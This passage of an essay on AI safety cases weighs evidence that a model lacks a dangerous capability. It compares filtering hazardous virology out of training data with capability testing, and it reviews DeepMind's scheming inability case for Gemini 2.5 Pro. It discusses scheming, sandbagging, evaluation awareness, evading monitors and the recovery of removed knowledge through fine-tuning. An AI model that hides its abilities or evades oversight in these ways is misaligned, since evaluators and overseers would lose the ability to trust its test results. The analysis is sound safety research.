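# Inability by design and inability found by testing as evidence in AI safety cases

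## Two ways to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability

An inability argument is the claim that an AI model is safe because it cannot do a particular harmful thing, even with its safeguards removed. Developers have relied heavily on such arguments and have usually supported them with tested inability, meaning that evaluators looked for the dangerous capability in the finished model and did not find it. Some developers can now also cite designed inability, meaning that they deliberately built the model without the capability, for instance by removing dangerous text from its training data.

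Two imaginary models score equally badly on a test of dangerous virology knowledge. Model A's developer trained it on everything available, including hazardous virology, while Model B's developer removed the hazardous virology from the data before training. The scores alone give no reason to trust one model more than the other. Model B's history might supply a second argument leg, meaning a self-contained line of argument with its own evidence and assumptions. It might be strong enough evidence that Model B needs less testing than Model A. Or it might add very little, if the filter missed things or if an attacker can easily put the knowledge back.

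The answer depends partly on how developers make these models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an immense amount of text and other data. The model acquires broad knowledge, stored in its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. In post-training, the developer refines the model. Much of this is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Some developers then release the model with open weights, which means anyone can download them. Others keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website or programming interface. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model further, for good or bad purposes, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

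### The standard inability argument

An inability argument usually forms part of a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the first formal use of the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The reviewer starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues also insist that a safety case must be about outcomes, because following a good process or design standard does not settle whether the system is safe. For Model B, "We filtered the data" is process evidence, which concerns how the developer made the system. A test score is product evidence, which comes from examining the finished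 system. A safety case can include process evidence only with an extra step that connects the filtering to something the model cannot do.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of safety argument, using the example of a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond might be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). An inability argument cannot rely on controls, so it has to hold even for a model running on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power and no restrictions.

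Developers have mostly used tests to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic reason, which is that developers discover what an AI model can do after training it, whereas engineers specify what an aircraft control system will do before they build it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recounts how Google DeepMind argued from tests for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model covertly pursuing its own goals would need both expert-level stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out a similar argument for cyberattacks, moving from risk models to stand-in tasks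 to evaluation results.

Clymer and colleagues break the standard argument into six premises. The table lists them in simplified wording, along with a judgment of what Model B's design record could contribute to each. A red team is a group that acts as the attacker, and proxy tasks are safe substitutes for dangerous tasks.

| Premise | What a design record can support | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
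| The red team has identified how users or the model could cause unacceptable outcomes if the model were unrestricted, for example openly released | Nothing directly | Expert analysis of threats |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out those strategies | A little: if a whole topic is missing from the training data, failure on a sample of questions is a better guide to the rest | Checks that the tasks track the real skills |
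| The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them | Nothing | Only tests can show this |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's ability at the tasks | A good deal: a separate reason to think there was no ability to bring out | Tests of the fine-tuning method itself |
| The model will stay incapable while in use, even as it learns or people modify it | Something: whether an attacker would have to teach the model or only remind it | Experiments on recovery cost, the computing, data and skill it takes to give a capability back |
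| The red team is competitive with real users, and with the model, at finding harmful strategies | Nothing | Evidence about the red team and likely attackers |

The design record is most helpful in supporting the premise that fine-tuning reliably reveals what a model can do. Elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, can fail in several ways. Clymer and colleagues note that the training examples may demonstrate a different method from the one the model would use, that there may be too few of them, and that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the fine-tuning. A model might also sandbag, which means performing below its real ability on a test. Each of these could explain Model A's low score. Model B's low score has a rival explanation, which is that the model never learned the material, and its developer had reason to expect a low score before anyone ran the test.

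The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of 100 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting with human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the human-expert reference of 31%. A large general-purpose model that did badly on questions like these would now be unusual, and a reviewer should probably suspect the testing before believing the score, though a small model might just be weak. Clymer and colleagues expected something like this in 2024, when they rated inability arguments from testing as practical and potentially strong, but as scaling badly, because very capable general systems would likely have some of the dangerous capabilities. Developers who want to keep claiming that such systems lack virology capabilities may have to design them that way.

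Even so, the design record cannot replace the test after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning teaches a model new things as well as bringing out what it already knows. Suppose Model B passes the virology test after a modest amount of training on virology papers. The premise then fails even if the model knew none of the material before that training, since an attacker with the weights could train it the same way.

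### Arguing from architecture and training data

In principle, an inability argument could rest on an understanding of the system instead of capability tests, as *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) says in a footnote. The paper's example, which it calls trivial, is that anyone who knows the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early text model from OpenAI, can conclude that it cannot process audio.

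The example is easy because GPT-2 accepts only text, so there is no need to test it on recordings, and no prompt will change the answer. Even in this case, Balesni and colleagues caution that arguments from a missing channel or tool get weaker as systems become more autonomous, because a system might acquire the tool without its developer intending it. For example, a text model with access to a transcription program can handle a recording well enough.

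Hazardous knowledge is a much harder case, because a language model learns it from the same unlabelled data as everything else. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) lists the obstacles: good labels are expensive across a huge dataset, harmful passages appear inside otherwise benign documents, and many concepts have both harmful and beneficial uses. The developer first needs a hazard definition, a statement of which knowledge or skills count as dangerous. In virology, there is no obvious line between the biology of a vaccine and the biology of a weapon.

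A model may also work out what the developer removed. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between various known cities and a place called only "City 50337". No document identified the city, but the model could say that it was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models facing complex patterns, and the researchers supplied about 5,000 distance statements for each hidden city, a far denser set of hints than a filtered library of biology would contain. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the researchers compared them, and both are now old models. Because Model B might infer a fact that nobody showed it, the argument that it lacks the fact has a gap that the GPT-2 argument does not have.

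### Ways to build a capability out

Filtering the pretraining data is the most direct method. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) checked every document against a list of biology keywords. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training set. In the fuller version of the pipeline, a small language model trained on expert-labelled examples scored the rest and removed those above a threshold. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded everything the keyword list caught. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered original. These models, alike except for the hazardous material in their training data, are the nearest real equivalent to Model A and Model B, except that the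 unfiltered one did learn the material. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs in much the same way for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both teams found that filtering lowered scores on hazardous questions without clear damage to other capabilities. However, the keywords in the O'Brien study came from a collection of documents that accompanies the benchmark the team later used to measure success, so the filter and the test could both miss a hazard absent from that collection.

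Another approach trains the model on the hazardous text but confines what it learns to parameters that the developer can delete. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small share of the network for this. Training on text labelled hazardous changes only the reserved parameters. These are switched off during training on text labelled benign, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text of uncertain status trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. In experiments on small models, unlabelled examples of the target material mostly changed the reserved parameters anyway, whereas a document that a filter misses can affect the entire model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each sensitive field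 its own removable module, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. A developer could then offer the virology module to vetted virologists and remove it for everyone else. An inability claim would be true only of the version without the module, and the full version would still exist on the developer's servers.

Developers could also train a model only on a narrow domain that excludes dangerous subjects. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, note that a coding assistant does not need most of a general model's knowledge, and that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities. But they also found that narrow training can fail to produce the skill the developer wants. In an artificial task, 27 of 40 networks learned a complex problem when their training also included the four simple problems it combined, while none of 40 learned it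 when trained on the complex problem alone. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad library of text. Narrow training is hardly an option for a general assistant that is meant to lack only virology knowledge, because the assistant has to cover many other subjects.

All of these differ from measures that developers apply after a model has learned the material. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, but Roland and colleagues point out that the capability remains intact and determined users can get at it. Refusal training therefore gives no support to an inability argument, which assumes that the safeguards are gone. Unlearning adjusts a trained model's weights to remove particular knowledge. It aims at real inability, but Roland and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a few examples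 rapidly restored the knowledge. A model after unlearning thus resembles Model A more than Model B, because it once learned the material and a low score may only mean that the knowledge has become hard to reach.

### What a precise claim has to state

"Model B cannot do dangerous virology" is too vague to check, partly because it leaves open which capability is missing. O'Brien and colleagues tested mainly for knowledge, with multiple-choice questions on six topics, while the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory troubleshooting. A model might lack one and have the other. The claim also has to specify the exact version of the model and, if the design is modular, which modules are present.

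O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool. For this purpose, Model B with web access is a different system from Model B without it, so a claim about one does not carry over to the other.

The claim must also specify the adversary's budget. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) grades attackers partly by the computing, laboratory access or expert help they could buy, and attackers in its lowest tier have less than $1,000. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy of matching its elicitation effort to the resources of the relevant attackers. The evaluators gave the company credit for this but rightly wanted to know what resources it meant. When Roland and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning would restore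 a removed capability, they used about half a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and described this as a limited adversary. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million, about 600 times as many, yet "resists fine-tuning" could describe either result.

Finally, the claim needs an expiry date. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example for a model that people reach through an online account. Their hypothetical developer allows for one year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding (the software that people build around a model to make it more useful), and for additional training that uses a tenth of the original pretraining compute. Once progress uses up either allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. If the model's weights are open, the developer can still write a new safety case, but it can't withdraw the copies if that case fails, so the original claim has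 to hold for as long as anyone might want to use them.

A claim about Model B that a reviewer could test might be that this version, with web search turned off, cannot give reliable troubleshooting help on a stated list of laboratory methods, even after an attacker with $10,000 and 100 million tokens of relevant text has fine-tuned it, and that this will remain true for twelve months. The figures are invented. Model A's developer could make the same claim but would have more trouble defending the part about the attacker, who might only need to draw out knowledge that Model A already has and Model B would have to be taught.

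## What test results on a finished model can show

A reviewer checking such a claim would want test results, but these show only how the model did on some test questions. The claim is about what happens when an attacker with $10,000 asks for help with a laboratory method. A test-based inability case has to argue from the test results to that claim, and most doubts about such cases concern the steps in that argument.

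*Safety case template for frontier AI*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), sets out those steps for cyberattacks. The developer starts with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, the AI system helps a technical non-expert match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests the model on the easiest scenarios of this kind, reasoning that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

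Nobody can run the real attack as a test, so evaluators use proxy tasks. The template suggests capture-the-flag exercises, where the model must find a string of characters hidden in a prepared computer system. One set of exercises tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To know what score would be worrying, evaluators need to know how well people at each skill level do with only an internet search. People in a study may not try as hard as real attackers, though. The template acknowledges that commercial pressure might tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

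Evaluators then try to elicit the model's full capabilities. If the risk model involves a sophisticated attacker, they should give the model tools such as a web browser, build scaffolding around it and fine-tune it on relevant data. They should keep revising this setup until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little improvement. If the model still scores below the threshold, the developer can argue that it cannot do the tasks, so it cannot help with the easiest attacks, so it probably cannot help with harder ones, and so the risk from known kinds of cyberattack is acceptable.

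The score is the only observation in the template's argument. The rest is inference, some of it unsupported, including the assumption that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons evaluators might underestimate a model. The template also excludes entirely new kinds of attack from testing, because nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has thought of. For these, the developer monitors how people use the system and keeps a plan for taking it offline. This is a sensible approach, but monitoring is a control and doesn't show that the model is unable to carry out such attacks.

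### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case of this type about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They argue that a model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment, to cause severe harm. They also argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

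The company supported the first branch mostly with argument. It considered how a model might sabotage code, research or people's decisions. It argued that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, and that a model under comparable oversight would therefore need skill comparable to theirs.

The evidence for the second branch came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the company's rules, as long as an overseer does not catch it. The awareness tests mostly check whether the model will change its own settings when they get in the way, such as by turning off a swear-word filter to write an angry email.

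*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, gives results from 50 attempts at each test. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every attempt at eight of the eleven awareness tests, and its highest success rate on the other three was 42%. It had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests but reached about 44% and 35% on the other two, similar to human performance. The second branch therefore depends mainly on awareness, and the technical report attributes the low risk of severe harm to the model's limited situational awareness.

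*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers then examined the case. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Later, two of them went through every step of the argument looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. The team also graded the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, each arguing that the case had not justified its conclusion.

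To grade the evidence, the reviewers asked whether the results would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. This is the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C), where E is the evidence and C is the claim. If the ratio is close to 1, the evidence hardly changes how likely the claim is. The reviewers did not publish numbers, because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, they used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. For both stealth and awareness, they judged that the test results moderately confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably do what the tests measure, but only weakly confirmed that it lacks the ability in deployment.

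The grade drops because a model could fail these tests and still have the ability in some other setting. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on whether the model would realise that it had to modify a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. That is a small number for the half of the evidence that matters most. The tests also mostly took place within a single session, whereas a deployed system can build up knowledge of its surroundings from memory, documents and tools. Among the stealth tests, the reviewers gave substantial weight to only two, one about covering tracks and one about evading a monitor. They treated the two near-human results as weak evidence against the company's claim.

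The reviewers criticized the first branch more strongly, but their evidence is mixed. They argued that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth, and gave two examples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, less than the $1 billion that the reviewers had chosen as a mark of severe harm. Both events were also accidents. The two examples are good objections to the headline claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but weaker objections to the narrower argument about scheming.

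The reviewers list 20 defeaters in their logical check of the argument and note that Google DeepMind had already raised ten of them. The company had conceded that its stealth tests might be too specific to show much about sabotaging code or research, and that its human scores came from very few people. It had also accepted that sandbagging, test awareness or later improvements in scaffolding could make the results underestimate the model's abilities. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that the company had not estimated how much risk these doubts left or explained why that risk was acceptable.

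Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft, but the published review includes no reply from the company. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research. They judged it as if it had informed the decision, which is a harsh standard if the company never meant it to support deployment.

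Two of the counter-cases matter for Model B. One is that behavioural tests of a black box, a system whose inner workings the evaluators do not examine, cannot support a high-stakes decision on their own. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and the reviewers say that no known method can do this by black-box testing alone. That figure is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because nobody knows what should count as one trial. But the reviewers also make the simpler point that traditional safety engineers combine tests with other evidence, such as formal analysis, operating experience and the reasons behind a design, while this case relied almost entirely on tests.

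The other counterargument is that product evidence is not enough without process evidence. The developer might change the model after testing it. The testing software might be faulty, or the model might have tampered with it. The company might relax its oversight under commercial pressure, or the staff might lack the necessary competence. None of these problems concerns the choice of training data, so a developer could filter that data perfectly and still have all of them. The complaint about black-box tests supports designed inability more, because a record of what the developer excluded, and why, is one of the kinds of evidence that the reviewers found missing.

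Google has continued to rely on the tests. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges, which left it below the company's threshold. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk because it should lack the capabilities that the dangerous scenarios require. If a model reaches the threshold for stealth and situational awareness, Google will carry out periodic assessments that may consider the company's defences and the model's tendencies. Google published this version of the framework ten days before the date on the review, so the framework is not a response to the review.

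### How a test can miss a real capability

Test tasks are sometimes too narrow, a particular problem in biology, where much of the skill is manual. Google describes the gap between model evaluations and real-world risk as an open question, so it considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. Model B's training record would make its failure on a sample of questions a better guide to how it would do on the rest of the subject. But the record would not help establish whether written questions measure the skills that matter in laboratory work, or reveal a hazard that the developer had left out of both the filter and the test.

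In other cases the tasks are suitable, but the evaluators do not elicit everything the model can do. In its cybersecurity tests, Google gave Gemini 3 Pro longer step limits and more tools than earlier models had, including web search, and warned that this ruled out a strict comparison. Some of the difference between the generations may therefore come from elicitation. Google also accepts that other people may put significantly more effort into eliciting a dangerous capability than it puts into assessing the risk. *Safety case template for frontier AI* gives the example of a state that could fine-tune a model on its private database of software vulnerabilities. The template recommends setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for this.

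Knowing that Model B never saw the relevant data would address only the concern that the evaluators missed the right prompt. No prompt can elicit virology that the model never learned and cannot infer, but the model could still find it with a web browser or learn it through further training on a private dataset.

The training record helps most with sandbagging. The template's main check is to fine-tune the model on examples of the task done well, since a model would have difficulty keeping its score down throughout that training. The check can fail if what the model learns from the examples does not carry over to new tasks. In 2024, the template's researchers were not very worried about sandbagging. They thought it very unlikely that frontier models could deceive evaluators in this way, and they considered sandbagging less relevant to a case that dealt only with misuse.

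Low test scores are much harder to interpret in the scheming case. The DeepMind reviewers point out that a model with some strategic awareness has both the ability and a reason to fail a test of that awareness on purpose. One would therefore expect a low score from either a harmless model or a dangerous one. Virology is different because the ability to hide knowledge is separate from the knowledge. A model can be very good at strategy and still know no virology, and Model B's developer can check this against its training records without relying on the model's cooperation. The argument depends on how well the filter worked, since a model could still hide whatever it learned from documents the filter missed.

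Developers cannot easily use the same argument for scheming. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, suggest that a developer could argue that a model cannot manipulate its staff because it lacks the prerequisites: situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind (the ability to reason about what other people think). But these abilities are useful, and the DeepMind reviewers note that developers are actively working to introduce many of them. A developer probably could not filter planning out of the training data and still have a useful assistant. Removing documents about AI systems and how companies test them is perhaps possible, and might reduce the model's general knowledge of its situation. The model could still learn the specifics during use, from its prompts, tools and memory.

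A model can also recognise that it is in a test. If it still tries its best, its score will be accurate, so recognition distorts a measurement of ability only when it changes what the model does. Google staff who read Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts found several in which its written reasoning showed awareness of being in an artificial environment. They looked for sandbagging and found none.

One of those transcripts suggests how a model that is hiding nothing could still score too low. This awareness test gives the model a broken calculator, which a situationally aware model might repair. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the calculator was wrong and considered fixing it, but then reasoned that odd tools in environments like this one are usually odd on purpose, and that a later check might depend on the calculator's odd answers. A model that acts on this reasoning will fail the test despite spotting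 the fault, and arguably because it understood its situation well.

More recently, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini models sometimes correctly recognised a simulated scenario as a test, which usually made them act more safely but occasionally led to misbehaviour. The models misbehaved around 2–3% of the time, and up to 8% when the automated auditor was trying to provoke them. Gemini 3 models also showed notably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5. These tests measured what a model tends to do, and recognition probably distorts them more than it distorts tests of what a model can do. Dassanayake and colleagues give a similar warning about staged temptations. But developers now consider the problem in tests of dangerous knowledge as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and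 deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Model B might recognise a virology test as easily as Model A would, but if it has no virology knowledge to withhold, recognising the test cannot change its score much. The training record therefore reduces this concern as much as it reduces the concern about sandbagging. It does not do so for tests of stealth and situational awareness, because nobody has removed those capabilities.

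### What only a test can show

A training record describes what went into a model, but it may be a poor guide to what the model can do with that material. One of Google's tests of AI research skills asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to build a language model without using division or exponentiation, which rules out the transformer, the standard modern design. *Gemini 2.5* reports that in one attempt the model took ideas from a different published design called MLP-Mixer. Someone with a complete list of the training documents could have checked whether any described MLP-Mixer, but could hardly have predicted that the model would use it here. Model B's developer would have similar trouble predicting how the model might use the ordinary biology deliberately left in its training data.

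The record may also be wrong about the model that people use. Someone might have mislabelled a batch of documents, added unfiltered text during post-training or released the wrong file. The filtering report would look the same in each case, but a virology test on the released weights might well reveal the mistake.

To get this benefit, evaluators have to test the weights that the developer releases, but they often test a closely related version instead. Google ran its stealth and awareness tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a preview version labelled 03-25, and outside groups tested one labelled 05-06. Google then applied its overall conclusion to versions up to 06-17. It also ran the stealth and awareness tests for Gemini 3 Pro on an earlier version, having judged that the final one was not materially more capable. Both judgments were inferences about weights on which Google had not reported running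 those tests, though they may well have been right.

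## What the record of how a model was built must contain

Releasing the right file is only one of the things a developer has to get right before claiming that it built a capability out. Model B's developer would need a record that supports five claims:

1. The hazard definition covers the ways in which someone could use the model to cause harm.
2. The filter removed the material that the definition describes.
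3. No later stage of training put the material back.
4. The released weights came from the training run in the record.
5. The tools and documents that people use with the model do not restore the capability.

The argument requires all five claims to be true. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each, and has no reason to think they are correlated, should be only about 59% sure that all five are true. If one is false, Model B may still lack the capability, but its developer will need a different argument to show that.

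### Deciding what counts as hazardous

A developer should start with specific ways of causing harm and work back to the knowledge that each requires. Convincing evidence would be a list of these routes, written by virologists and security experts who preferably did not build the filter, showing which part of the definition covers each step. O'Brien and colleagues instead borrowed their definition from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark whose questions are fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous knowledge. That was reasonable for an experiment on filtering, but they acknowledge that a real developer would have to draw careful boundaries, and that doing so usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit.

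*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that removing all science with harmful uses would make a model far less useful for medicine and security. Even a broad definition of what to remove would not stop a model from inferring what is missing, for example by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimization techniques. The filter's error rates would not reveal this, because the filter would have removed everything it was supposed to remove.

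The definition has to cover different forms of material as well as different subjects, because a list of technical terms would do little to catch an unlabelled diagram. O'Brien and colleagues filtered English text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training data included more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video, some of it as transcripts and captions.

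### One documented filter

*Deep Ignorance* is a good model for the part of the record that covers filtering. O'Brien and colleagues started with two collections of papers that accompany WMDP-Bio, one of 24,453 papers on the hazardous topics and one of 66,360 on general biology. They had a language model read 15,231 of the hazardous papers, pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the hazardous papers, which left 6,178 terms.

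The researchers ran this list over about 410 million pretraining documents and flagged 8.42% of them, or roughly 35 million. They also flagged 9.36% of a smaller dataset used in mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on higher-quality and more specialized text. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder version used a classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, to check the flagged mid-training documents, and removed 4.96% of the mid-training dataset.

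The classifier scored each chunk of a document from 0 (safe) to 1 (hazardous), and the researchers set an extremely cautious threshold, removing the whole document if any chunk scored above 0.0105. A threshold of 0.5 for both datasets removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the mid-training documents. The share of documents removed therefore depends heavily on how cautious the developer is, and is a poor measure of how much hazardous material there was or how much is left.

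A reviewer needs the filter's error rates. On a test set of about 30,000 labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98.2% of the hazardous ones, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The share of flagged documents that are hazardous must be far lower in the full dataset, because hazardous documents made up 36% of the test set and are much rarer on the web. False positives, which are harmless documents flagged as hazardous, leave the model with less knowledge of harmless biology but do not weaken the safety argument.

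The 98.2% matters more, but it is less reassuring than it looks because it is an estimate only for scientific papers and imitations of them. Nearly all the hazardous documents in the test set were papers, or versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The other 1,027 came from the web, but the researchers had drawn them from pages that the keyword list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. The figure therefore does not show how many hazardous web pages the list missed. The classifier could not catch those pages, since it examined only what the list had flagged.

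### What a 1% miss rate leaves behind

Suppose a developer has a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.1% is hazardous, and a filter that catches 99% of the hazardous material:

- Hazardous tokens before filtering: 10 trillion × 0.1% = 10 billion
- Hazardous tokens after filtering: 10 billion × 1% = 100 million

The 0.1% is invented, but the size of the corpus is realistic. OpenAI reports training GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The remaining 100 million tokens are about two-thirds the length of the whole collection of 24,453 hazardous papers, which had roughly 150 million. They would be scattered through the corpus at a rate of about one in 100,000, though, and the total doesn't show whether a model would learn anything dangerous from them.

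The number of documents that contain a fact affects whether any copy of it survives filtering. If 1,000 documents contain a fact and the filter has a 1% chance of missing each one, about ten copies will survive, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%. If only five documents contain the fact, the chance that any copy survives is about 5%. A filter like this is much better at removing obscure facts than widely repeated ones, which is encouraging if the obscure facts are the dangerous ones.

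This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, which they probably are not. A filter trained on scientific papers might miss every forum post on a topic, or every document in another language. The content of the missed documents matters too. A few complete laboratory manuals might teach a model much more than a hundred million tokens of passing references in news stories. Models also differ in how much they learn from a few examples and how well they can infer what is missing.

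The miss rate is also hard to measure. In the example, only about one in 100,000 of the documents that pass the filter is hazardous, if hazardous documents are of average length. Someone who read a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 10% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would require reading about 300,000. A developer could reduce the reading by having a language model search for suspicious documents, but would then have to measure how many hazardous documents the language model missed.

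These problems grow with the size of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues used 500 billion tokens in the main part of pretraining. If a corpus of 10 trillion tokens had the same share of hazardous text and the filter missed the same fraction of it, 20 times as much would remain. Even at the smaller scale, the researchers had to train and test models to learn that their filter had removed enough to lower benchmark scores.

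### Later stages of training

A developer can undo good filtering by adding the same material later. Mid-training is an obvious risk because its data often includes more science. Academic papers supplied about 23% of the tokens in the mid-training data that O'Brien and colleagues used, so they filtered this dataset too. They also ran the keyword list over almost 99,000 documents of practice questions before using them to check that the models were familiar with multiple-choice tests.

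Keeping this up for a production model would take much more work. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra. It also used specialized models, including some from other companies, partly to add data in subjects where it was scarce. Other material came from users' conversations and from professionals who wrote examples of their work. Some of the data dates from as late as August 6, 2026, four weeks before the model went on sale in the EU.

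If an older model learned virology from unfiltered data, the text it writes for a newer model could contain some of that virology. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, carries the same risk. The developer can filter the generated text, but a filter built from scientific papers might not recognize the same facts in a chatbot's step-by-step answer. The record should therefore list every dataset and every model that supplied training text, with the filtering results for each. Even deliberately false material needs checking, because O'Brien and colleagues found that training on incorrect biology often raised their filtered models' scores, perhaps by helping them exploit weaknesses in the test.

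Reinforcement learning is harder to document. In this stage a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Much of the text it learns from is its own output, which the developer cannot screen in advance. A model that can search the web during practice may bring in pages that the filter would have removed. A model that receives rewards for solving laboratory problems may get better at them without reading any new document, because the grading reflects expert knowledge. The developer would need to record the tasks, the tools and the source of the rewards. It would also make sense to run the hazard tests before and after this stage, although the developer would then be relying on product evidence.

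### From the training run to the user

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models of the same size and architecture that differed mainly in their data filtering and added safeguards. Someone could easily upload an unfiltered model by mistake. To catch this, a developer can record a hash of the final weights in the training log. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it will almost certainly change if the file does. A matching hash shows that the released file is the one in the log, but not that the log describes the training accurately, so an outside reviewer would also need access to the logs and perhaps to the training systems.

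Developers produce many versions of a model, and their documents do not always distinguish between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company saves snapshots throughout training and tested the final ones unless otherwise stated. OpenAI's training summary, however, covers GPT-6 Astra and all later releases of the model, so a reader could not tell from it whether a later release had extra training data.

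Tools are a weakness even if the record is perfect up to this point, because filtered models can use hazardous text they are given. O'Brien and colleagues offer the partial defence that an attacker who can find the right paper with a search tool could simply read it, so the model may add little. This argument is more persuasive for looking up a fact than for troubleshooting, where a novice may need help understanding the paper and applying it to the problem.

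A company that keeps its weights private can choose which tools to connect and for which users, but this choice is a control, so it cannot support an inability argument. If the weights are public, anyone can connect a search tool. The developer then has to either limit its claim to the model without tools, or test the model with good sources and show that it still gives little dangerous help.

### What developers disclose

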